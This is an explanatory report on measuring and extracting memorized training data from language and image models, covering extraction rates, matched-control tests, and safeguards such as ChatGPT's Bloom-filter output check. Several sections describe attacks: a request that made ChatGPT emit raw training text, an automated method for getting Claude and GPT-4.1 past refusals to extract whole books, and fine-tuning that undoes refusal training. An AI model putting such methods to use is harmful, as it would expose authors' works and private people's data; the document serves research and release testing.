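Cooper and colleagues reproduced part of this work and got the same rates for two Pythia models. They also found that the original software had left out the token that marks the start of a text. Adding it raised the ceiling for Pythia 1B from 5.27 to 5.52 percent, so the omission made little difference.

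To report a single rate, a tester has to choose how large p must be for a passage to count as extracted. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 percent, or one copy in 1,000 attempts. This is stricter than it looks, because to reach it over 50 tokens, the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87 percent on (geometric) average. When they tested the threshold on books published after the models were trained, it produced almost no false alarms.

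### Adding up the near-copies

A single pass gives the probability of one exact suffix. The probability of any near-copy is the sum of the probabilities of all variants within the permitted number of edits, and there are too many variants to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants with at most one token replaced, and about 1.25 trillion with at most two. Random sampling can estimate the sum, but it is slow because a reliable estimate for a passage at the 0.1 percent limit takes about 100,000 outputs.

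Almost all of these variants can be ignored. Replacing "the" with "jazz" in a famous sentence is a single edit, but no decent model is likely to do it. In their 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues look only for the probable variants, using a modified form of beam search. Beam search is a way of generating text that follows several continuations at once. Their version works like this:

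1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, recording the exact probability of each continuation under top-k sampling.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations and discard the rest.
3. Extend each of the 20 by its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Continue to the 50th token, and this time keep all 800 candidates.
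5. Add up the probabilities of the candidates that are within five edits of the true suffix.

The total is a lower bound. Each candidate is a different text with an exactly known probability, so nothing is counted twice or overestimated. But the search may have discarded some near-copies, which would have raised the total. For example, a near-copy that begins with an unlikely word can drop out at an early step even if the model would have completed the rest perfectly.

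The bound is unlikely to be zero for a passage that the model has memorized, although it can be. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, because the most probable token is at least as likely. Ten such tokens would reduce the probability of the continuation to at most 1 in 1,024, which is below the 0.1 percent limit. A continuation that meets the limit by itself can therefore contain at most nine such tokens out of 50, and the search concentrates on continuations of this kind. The search is less dependable when the probability is spread over many variants that are each very unlikely.

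Cooper and colleagues also tried discarding any partial text that could no longer finish within five edits of the original. If only substitutions count as edits, the software counts mismatches and drops a text at the sixth. If insertions and deletions also count, a later edit can bring the two texts back into line, so the software has to track the smallest distance still achievable. Discarding texts this way leaves more room for promising candidates, and the search can stop early once none remain.

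The whole search takes about as much computation as generating 20 random outputs. For one *Gatsby* passage, it gave a lower bound of about 0.01 on the probability that Llama 2 7B would produce a near-copy. That bound was 89 percent of the estimate from 10,000 random outputs. A sample of 20 random outputs contained no near-copies.

For the sentence about Tom and Daisy, the probability of a near-copy is at least 0.716, which is five times the probability of an exact copy. A better than 95 percent chance of getting at least one near-copy therefore takes only three attempts, compared with 20 for an exact copy.

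The effect on overall rates is smaller but still large. These are the results for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages:

| How a passage qualifies | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test finds about four times as many passages as the strictest. Counting near-copies accounts for slightly more of the increase than using probabilities, and a developer who made only one of these changes would miss many passages.

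Exact matching misses more as models grow. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 *Gatsby* passages qualified only through near-copies, compared with 76 with Llama 2 7B. Some of these near-copies are very likely outputs. Llama 2 70B produces one that differs from the original by a single space with a probability of 0.777.

A developer who cares about near-copies has to measure them, because the data don't support multiplying the exact rate by a fixed factor to allow for them. For the typical extractable *Gatsby* passage, the exact text accounted for about 28 percent of the total probability with Llama 2 7B, and for less with the larger models. For OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, the exact text accounted for a much smaller share, which rose slightly with model size.

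### Two hundred books

All these rates except the *Gatsby* results are averages over many documents. An author would rather know what a model can reproduce from one particular book. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They drew half of the 200 at random and hand-picked the rest, which included popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

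The testing software moved a sliding window through each book. It took a 100-token passage from the start, calculated the probability of the passage's suffix, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 passages this way. The passages overlap because outsiders don't know where the developer's software divided the text during training, and a memorized stretch may show up only if the passage begins in the right place.

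The researchers then calculated the book's coverage, which is the share of its text that lies in passages the model can reproduce at a stated probability, written τ:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with p ≥ τ ÷ all characters in the book

A character counts toward coverage if at least one suffix containing it qualifies, and each character appears in about 20 suffixes. Coverage is therefore a looser measure than the share of passages extracted, and the two are not directly comparable. The table shows coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* at three values of τ. All three models were trained on both books.

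| Model | Book | τ = 1% | τ = 10% | τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

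At the 0.1 percent limit, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is about 96 percent. The model covers almost none of *Sandman Slim*, which is consistent with the result of a different method, the failed attempt to generate that book from its opening. The table has an exception to the rule that larger models memorize more. At τ = 50%, Pythia 12B covers twice as much of *Sandman Slim* as Llama 3.1 70B, although both amounts are tiny.

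High coverage does not necessarily mean that someone could extract the whole book. The test supplies 50 tokens of the original each time, so a reader would already need about half the text to get the rest this way. A suffix at the 0.1 percent limit might take 1,000 attempts to produce, and the reader would have no way to tell which output was correct. A model did generate almost all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words, but Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case.

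Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. The models produced little of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*, for example, beyond the copyright notice. They reproduced parts of other books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes, but nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. A low figure at the standard prefix length is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorized a book. But some parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* did not appear at any prefix length, even though the model had memorized most of the book.

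Models of similar size also differed greatly on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek v1 67B. The makers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so part of the difference may come from the training data. At a given size, newer versions of Llama also typically memorized more of particular books than older ones did, which the use of Books3 can't explain because Meta trained all of them on it.

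An average over many books would have shown almost none of this memorization. Cooper and colleagues also ran the usual kind of test on Books3, using three samples of 40,000 passages, with ten passages from each of 4,000 random books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate of the models they tested, at about 0.6 percent. Yet it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and over half of that book lies in suffixes that the model reproduces at least one time in four.

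Both can be true because one book out of 200,000 makes up just 0.0005 percent of the collection. If Llama could no longer reproduce any of *1984*, the average would fall by only 0.0005 percentage points. A rate of 0.6 percent could mean that the model has memorized 0.6 percent of every book, or 1,200 books completely and nothing of the others. A random sample of 4,000 books has about a 1 in 50 chance of including *1984*. Drawing more passages would make the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't show how much of *1984* the model has memorized.

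A developer therefore needs results for individual works as well as an average, but testing takes so much computing time that it has to choose which works to test. The study used 394 GPU-days for just over 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. Testing one model on every book in Books3 would take roughly 70 years on a single GPU at that rate. Popular and widely quoted books are a reasonable place to start, because the most heavily memorized titles were often of that kind, but a developer that tested only books it expected to be memorized could easily have left out *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half of the study's sample.

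## Telling memorized text from predictable text

The rates in the previous section count reproduced training passages, including some that a model would produce even if it had never trained on them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that contains a request to calculate 2 to the power of 100, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic will produce those digits whether or not it has seen the document.

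To find out how much of a measured rate comes from memorization, testers need to run the same test on matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that were certainly not in the training data. If the model reproduces the controls just as often, the measured rate is no evidence of memorization.

### Prompts that give the answer away

In the extreme case from the first section, Cooper and colleagues asked a chatbot to repeat passages. It repeated 70.1 percent of those in its training data and 70.6 percent of those that were not. No researcher would use this prompt to measure memorization, but a published method has a similar weakness.

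In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. They reasoned that a shorter prompt cannot contain the whole text, so the rest must come from the model. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt, mostly gibberish, for the 17-token line. They then tried a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2's training ended. The search again found a shorter prompt, which had 22 tokens and contained several of Brunson's words, including "worst" and "possible scenario".

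Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that, because it also gives a positive result for a sentence the model cannot have memorized. One weakness of the Brunson result is that Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the rule for success, because the published software often accepted prompts that did not produce the text. Their rule accepts an average token probability of 0.9, which over 23 tokens can mean as little as a 9 percent chance of getting the whole remark.

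Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, suggest a stricter rule that counts a text as memorized only if a search finds many different prompts that produce it. In their experiments, such searches almost always failed for text the model had not memorized. The rule still relies on a comparison with unmemorized text, but it does not let the tester choose a false-positive rate.

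Prompts can also reveal the personal data being tested. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a multilingual model with 13 billion weights the 100 tokens that came before email addresses and phone numbers in its training data. The model completed 527 email addresses, about 1 percent of those tested, and 118 phone numbers. But the prompts in these cases already contained, on average, about 90 percent of the email address or 85 percent of the phone number, by a measure of shared characters. Some included a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two.

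When Luo and colleagues left out prompts with a large overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero across 32 languages. The model may still have memorized some of the addresses they left out, since an address can be both memorized and easy to guess. Matched controls are a better way to separate memorization from guessing, because the tester can keep the easy cases.

### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with controls into a statistical test, known as a conformal test. It works with any method of scoring passages, such as the probability that the model generates the suffix. The steps are:

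1. Collect controls in the same way as the passages under test, so that they match in source, format and length.
2. Before looking at any scores, choose an acceptable false-positive rate, meaning the chance of calling an unseen passage memorized.
3. Score the controls and the passage under test with the same model, decoding rule and type of prompt.
4. Calculate the passage's p-value from the formula below.
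5. Call the passage memorized if its p-value is no higher than the chosen rate.

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

Suppose the developer of Larkspur, the invented model, has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If three controls score at least as high as a passage, its p-value is 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4 percent, so the developer can call the passage memorized. The developer can get the same answer with less work by checking whether the passage scores higher than the tenth-highest control, because the p-value is 1 percent or less when at most nine controls score at least as high as the passage.

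If the passage was not in the training data, it is no different from a control, and its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 percent chance of landing in the top ten, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties can only lower this chance. With 999 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1 percent, so a developer who wants a lower false-positive rate needs more controls.

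The test also works with prompts that give the answer away, provided the tester uses the same type of prompt on the controls. The controls' scores then rise too, which raises the threshold.

A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, for example if the model needs a longer prefix to reproduce it, as Llama 3.1 70B did for much of *Beloved*. The test limits false positives but doesn't estimate how many memorized passages it misses. The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so if a developer tested 10,000 unseen passages at a 1 percent rate, about 100 would pass.

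### The calibrated memorization rate

To estimate an overall rate, Cooper and colleagues subtract the false positives:

calibrated memorization rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate

Cooper and colleagues applied this to the earlier OLMo 2 32B results, which cover 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and the model's training cutoff in December 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no for each passage, so the tester can't choose the false-positive rate and has to accept the rate the controls produce. Cooper and colleagues call this rate the false-positive floor.

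| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70% |

With 10-token suffixes, a tester without controls would have overstated memorization by about a third. Subtracting the control rate corrects the total but does not identify which matches are false positives. With 50-token suffixes, the control rate hardly matters. It comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

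Longer passages provide more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduces fewer of them. The table's two rows are not directly comparable because their false-positive rates are very different. A tester who uses probabilities instead of greedy decoding can set the same false-positive rate for both. At 0.1 percent, a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if the model generates it with a probability above 0.95, and the calibrated memorization rate is 1.06 percent. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold is only about 1 in 110,000, and the calibrated rate is 2.64 percent.

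The result depends heavily on the quality of the controls. Cooper and colleagues found 12 controls that contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the calibrated rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest false-positive rate they could use, about 0.02 percent. The effect is so large because the threshold at that false-positive rate is the highest control score, and a memorized passage among the controls can push it close to 1.

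Contaminated controls make the estimate too low, but badly matched controls can make it too high. Dang and Mohaisen describe how this happened in research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. Critics found that the training and non-training texts in some studies differed in date or subject, and that "blind" methods could use these differences to outperform the published attacks.

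Wikipedia articles from 2024 could cause the same problem. They contain names and events that don't appear in OLMo's training data, which may make them harder to predict than older articles even if the model has memorized neither. The floor would then be too low. But it would have to be about 18 times too low to account for all the matches in the 50-token greedy result, which seems unlikely.

### Memorized passages that nobody could extract

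The conformal test does not apply to a single book, because there is no larger population of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues instead compare a book from Llama 3.1's training data with one that the same author published after the training cutoff. They slide a window through both books, as in the study of 200 books, and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

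Before setting the threshold, they remove older text that the newer book quotes. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data. They use Claude to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checks each one before removing it.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column counts only passages that score at least 100,000 times the threshold.

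| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share memorized | Share with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | Almost none | Almost none |

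Over 50 tokens, a threshold of 10^-21 corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 38 percent per token. No original passage in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeds this threshold, but passages above it cover over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*.

*Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its passages exceeded the threshold, so the method does not find memorization in every book a model has trained on. The evidence is limited because there is only one control book for each author and no false-positive rate. *The Da Vinci Code* is also so famous that the training data must have included a great deal about its plot, which could make its text easier to predict than a new novel's. But this familiarity would have to raise scores enormously to explain the 55.6 percent of the book that remains at the higher threshold.

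Most of this memorized text is out of reach. A passage with a probability of 10^-21 takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95 percent chance of producing it once. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage is "extractably memorized" only if it meets two conditions:

- Its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls.
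- A fixed procedure generates it within a stated query budget, with at least a stated probability.

If each passage can be queried 100,000 times and must be extracted with 95 percent probability, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and at least 18.7 percent is extractable if up to five edits are allowed. The measured rate also depends on the search method. Using a small fraction of that computation, beam search found exact text covering 1.8 percent of the book that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts.

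For a release gate, the 12.3 percent is more useful than the 68.5 percent because it covers text that someone could plausibly obtain. The figure still applies only to someone who already has the 50 tokens before each passage. Cooper and colleagues chose 100,000 queries only as an illustration, and a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot limit the number of queries people run.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

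Two studies from 2025 seem to undermine extraction as evidence of memorization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, they collected training passages whose 25-token suffix it could produce from the 25-token prefix. Then they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

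Many of these passages came from web templates. A genealogy site, for example, has one page on the origins of the Irish McSweeney family and another on those of the English Ragsdale family. Such pages differ in little more than the name, so deleting one leaves nearly identical text in the others. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the passages that the new models completed and found near-duplicates of every one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model, also found that many of the passages the original model completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

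Liu and colleagues then tried a much stricter filter, deleting any text that shared a five-token run with the chosen passages. This removed about 31 percent of the training data. The new model completed only about 1 percent of the passages, and more of these were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

Morris and colleagues argue more broadly that people can prompt a model to output almost any text, and that prompting with a passage's own prefix does not separate memorization from good prediction. They trained GPT-style models on 64-token pieces of web text, after an extra round of deduplication. When the training set was very small, the models completed every piece from a 32-token prefix. As the training set grew, the completion rate fell until it nearly matched the rate on text the models had not seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that with a large enough deduplicated dataset,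 all successful extraction is due to generalization.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. A model trained on many near-copies of a page has in effect trained on the page itself, so completing it is memorization.

This is a convincing explanation of the 40 percent, but Liu and colleagues largely give it themselves. Their main conclusion is that exact overlap is a poor test of whether a text was in the training data. To support this, they fine-tuned models on altered copies of texts the models had not seen. Even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce a text word for word after training on copies in which random tokens had replaced about half of the original tokens. The reply also doesn't account for the five-token filter, which must have removed most near-duplicates along with the exact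 copies.

The reply is weaker against Morris and colleagues because they compared training text with unseen text from the same source, much as a matched comparison requires. Near-duplicates in the unseen text could have raised their baseline, but their result may be correct for typical text that a model sees only once. It is an average, though, so it could hold even if a few works were heavily memorized. It can't explain why so much of *The Da Vinci Code* scores higher than anything original in *The Secret of Secrets*. Both studies give good reason to use controls, but not to dismiss extraction that passes a matched comparison.

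### What a developer can do with the training set

Outsiders usually have to guess what a model trained on, and their safest controls are texts from after the training cutoff. A developer can instead set aside a random sample of documents before training. These match the training documents in date, subject and source, which avoids the unfamiliar names and events that later texts introduce. The developer can also discard any control that has a near-duplicate in the training data.

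The same search shows whether a passage the model completes comes from a novel or a page template. Outsiders can check this only for models with public training data, such as OLMo.

The most direct check is to train a second model without the passage and its near-duplicates, and see whether it still completes the text. Few developers could afford this for a large model, so most would have to try it on smaller ones. Setting documents aside as controls costs very little by comparison, but the developer has to do it before the model trains on them.

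## Extraction attacks and the safeguards they meet

Matched controls can show that a model has memorized a passage, but not whether an outsider could extract it. Most of the tests so far used base models without filters and prompted them with the real text that comes before each passage. In an extraction attack, testers use only the access an outsider might have, try to make the system produce training data, and then check what they obtained.

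An extraction attack gives a lower bound on how much training data a model can reproduce. If testers recover 600 passages, a better attack may find more. A successful attack can therefore justify blocking a release, but a failed one shows only that the methods tried recovered nothing within their budget, not that the model is safe.

### The early attacks on text models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues described the first practical attack on a large language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, to generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. Some samples were generated without a prompt and others from a few tokens of text found online.

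Nearly all of this was ordinary text, so the researchers needed a way to pick out the copies. Choosing the samples to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability worked badly, because language models also assign high probability to loops such as "I love you. I love you." Comparing GPT-2 with a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program worked better. GPT-2 was more likely to have memorized a text if the text was much more predictable to GPT-2 than to the other program.

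The researchers picked 1,800 candidates and searched for them online, and OpenAI then checked them against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorized. With the best combination of methods, 67 of 100 candidates were memorized. The 604 included news stories and software licences, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One memorized string of 87 random characters appeared in a single training document, which repeated it ten times.

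Carlini and colleagues called their total an "extremely loose lower bound", partly because they had inspected only 0.3 percent of the samples. Small changes to a prompt could also greatly change how much memorized text the model produced. GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly when they prompted it with the opening digits, and the first 799 when they put the words "pi is" before those digits.

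The standard test still found far more memorized text than any attack had recovered. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that the attacks had mostly worked, but nobody had been able to check enough of the output. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and automatically searched the training data for matches. Between 0.16 and 1.44 percent of the generated tokens belonged to exact copies of passages from it at least 50 tokens long.

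They also compared the attack with the standard test on 16,647 training passages, using GPT-J and several hundred billion tokens of output:

| | Standard test finds it | Standard test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack finds it | 1,799 | 618 |
| Attack misses it | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered just over a third of the passages that the standard test found, without using their openings. It also recovered 618 that the standard test missed. A developer who ran only one would miss some memorized text that the other finds.

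The same attack barely worked on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced belonged to copies of training data, the lowest rate of any model in the study. The researchers then found an unusual type of request that made the model produce raw, web-like text instead of chat responses, which raised the rate of copying about 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 percent contained some that the model had memorized.

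Even these figures are too low. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. When they searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found copies of 150, while the automatic search had found 70. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the attack.

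### Attacks on image generators

Image generators need a different attack, because testers can't search images for an exact run of tokens. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set as prompts and generated 500 images per caption, 175 million in all.

Each image starts from different random noise, so a model that isn't copying should produce 500 different images. If at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers treated them as probable copies of a training image. They compared the images tile by tile because plain grey backgrounds had made many unrelated pictures look alike. They recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined, including company logos and photographs of individuals.

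The paper's abstract reports over a thousand extracted images in total, most of them from small models the researchers trained themselves. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the number from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images, at 1,280, and notes that the method needed a known training set and several models trained on different parts of it. An outsider attacking a commercial image generator would not have the training set or those models.

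The study can't provide a general rate either, because the researchers chose the images the model was most likely to reproduce. Even prompts chosen to extract training images often produce only partial copies. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts known to trigger memorized images. Only 2.1 percent of the outputs were pixel-level copies, all from five training images. Most of the memorization was in the images' layout.

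Verbatim copying is much rarer in newer image models trained on deduplicated data, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). But an attack that checks only for copies of whole images may miss partial copying. In one example from *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a memorized product image in full, but its output still contained recognizable elements, such as a person in a particular pose.

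### Whole books from production systems

The strongest recent evidence about text comes from Ahmed and colleagues' study of production systems, which are models that companies run for customers with safeguards in place. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four of these systems through the companies' paid APIs for developers.

The researchers gave each system the first sentence or two of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the system refused, the book ended, or they reached a limit on requests. They supplied no further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so they used a known automated method of getting past refusals, with a limit of 10,000 attempts.

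These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, scored by near-verbatim recall. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| System | Attempts to get past refusals | Share of book recovered | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
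| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers also recovered at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude, but most runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less. As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. The attempt failed at the first step on every model.

This table isn't a fair way to rank the four companies, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each system and mostly report the best single run. With Gemini, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed how much of the book the model reproduced.

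GPT-4.1's score was low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and that refusal is little evidence of whether it had memorized the second. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, so a release test that counts a single refusal as a pass could give a different result when repeated.

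Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book than spending over $100 on a chatbot. This argument is reasonable for bestsellers but doesn't apply to private records, which may have no other source. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT cost two cents per passage, which would hardly have deterred anyone looking for personal data.

### The safeguards around ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually specific description of four layers of protection against regurgitation. OpenAI filed it in September 2026 to defend itself against a group of authors, so its claims about how well the layers work need independent support.

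Two of the layers affect what the model memorizes. The first is removing repeated text from the training data, which OpenAI has done since at least 2019. It extended this to near-copies for GPT-3 and later looked for passages that many documents quote, such as extracts in book reviews. The second is a set of training choices that discourage memorization. The software goes through the whole training set before reusing any excerpt. OpenAI also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Both make it harder for the model to rely on peculiarities of a single example.

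The other two layers restrict what the model outputs. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text, and a filter checks their output as they generate it. OpenAI calls the refusal training "enormously successful" based on its own evaluations, but its description of the four layers includes no failure rates.

### How a Bloom filter works

OpenAI considers it infeasible to compare every output with all of its training data. It instead uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a sequence belongs to a set without storing the sequences themselves. A Bloom filter works like this:

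1. Start with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. To add a sequence, run it through several hash functions. Each one turns the text into the number of a position in the row. Set the bits at those positions to 1.
3. To check a sequence, run it through the same functions and look at the bits. If any of them is 0, the sequence is not in the set. If they are all 1, it probably is.

Suppose the row has ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and there are three hash functions. One passage sets bits 1, 4 and 7, and another sets bits 2, 4 and 9. A new sentence that maps to bits 1, 3 and 9 can't be in the set, because bit 3 is still 0. But a sentence that maps to bits 2, 7 and 9 produces a match even though nobody added it, because the two stored passages set all three bits between them.

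This kind of error is a false positive, and a larger row makes it rarer. With m bits, n stored sequences and k hash functions, the chance of a false positive on one check is approximately

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A filter with ten bits per stored sequence and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of about 0.8 percent, which is far too high for a chatbot. A reply of 500 tokens contains 451 overlapping sequences of 50 tokens, and if the filter checks them all, about 98 percent of entirely original replies will set off at least one false alarm. With 30 bits per sequence and 21 hash functions, only about one original reply in 4,000 will do so. At that setting, a filter for a billion sequences takes up 3.75 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

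A Bloom filter never misses an exact sequence that the developer has added to it. Like other exact-match filters, it usually misses near-copies, because changing a single token almost always changes which bits the filter checks. It also can't recognize a passage that the developer never added.

The second weakness matters a great deal here because OpenAI filled the filter with sequences that its internal tests had found its models were prone to regurgitate. The filter's coverage therefore depends on how good those tests were. If an outsider finds a new way to make the model produce memorized text, some of that text may be missing from the filter because the internal tests didn't elicit it. To test the filter fairly, a developer has to use attacks that played no part in choosing its contents.

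### Weights, developer interface or finished product

A developer could apply a release gate to the weights alone, to the interface it sells to other software developers (the API), or to the finished product, and the results can differ widely. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 percent exactly, although it had memorized all 1,000 and produced them during the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, completed 75 percent.

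Testing the weights as well as the product shows the developer how much text the safeguards are holding back. There is a good argument for testing only the product, since most people never use the bare weights and a developer arguably shouldn't withhold a chatbot because of text its users cannot obtain. But a low score for the product may depend entirely on refusals that someone will later learn to get around, as happened with ChatGPT. The result for the weights also stays valid as long as they don't change, while the product needs retesting after every change to the filter or hidden instructions.

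For a hosted model, the API is usually a harder test than the chat product because customers have more control over it. They may be able to change how the model picks tokens, and some companies let them fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. The parties in the New York litigation also dispute what to test. According to PPC Land, the plaintiffs' experts sent over 250 million prompts to non-public models and API-only configurations.

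When a company publishes its model's weights, the output filter no longer protects anything. Deduplication and careful training still help because they reduce how much training data can be recovered from the weights. Refusal training also changes the weights, but recent evidence suggests further training can undo much of its effect.

### Whether fine-tuning brings memorized text back

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then gave them summaries of scenes from books by 32 other authors and generated 100 passages for each scene. The prompts contained no extracts from the books, but plot summaries often repeat an author's exact phrases, so the researchers discounted matches that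 overlapped with the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the study's 81 test books. After fine-tuning, the longest exact runs exceeded 460 words. Across the three models, the matches covered an average of 48.5 percent of each book.

That average overstates the effect, because a match needed only five words. Over three quarters of the covered text lay in runs of five to nine words, which an author's stock phrases or a lucky guess could partly explain. Runs of at least 50 words covered only about 3 percent of the text on average, but far more of some books. With GPT-4o, such runs covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of *The Hunger Games*.

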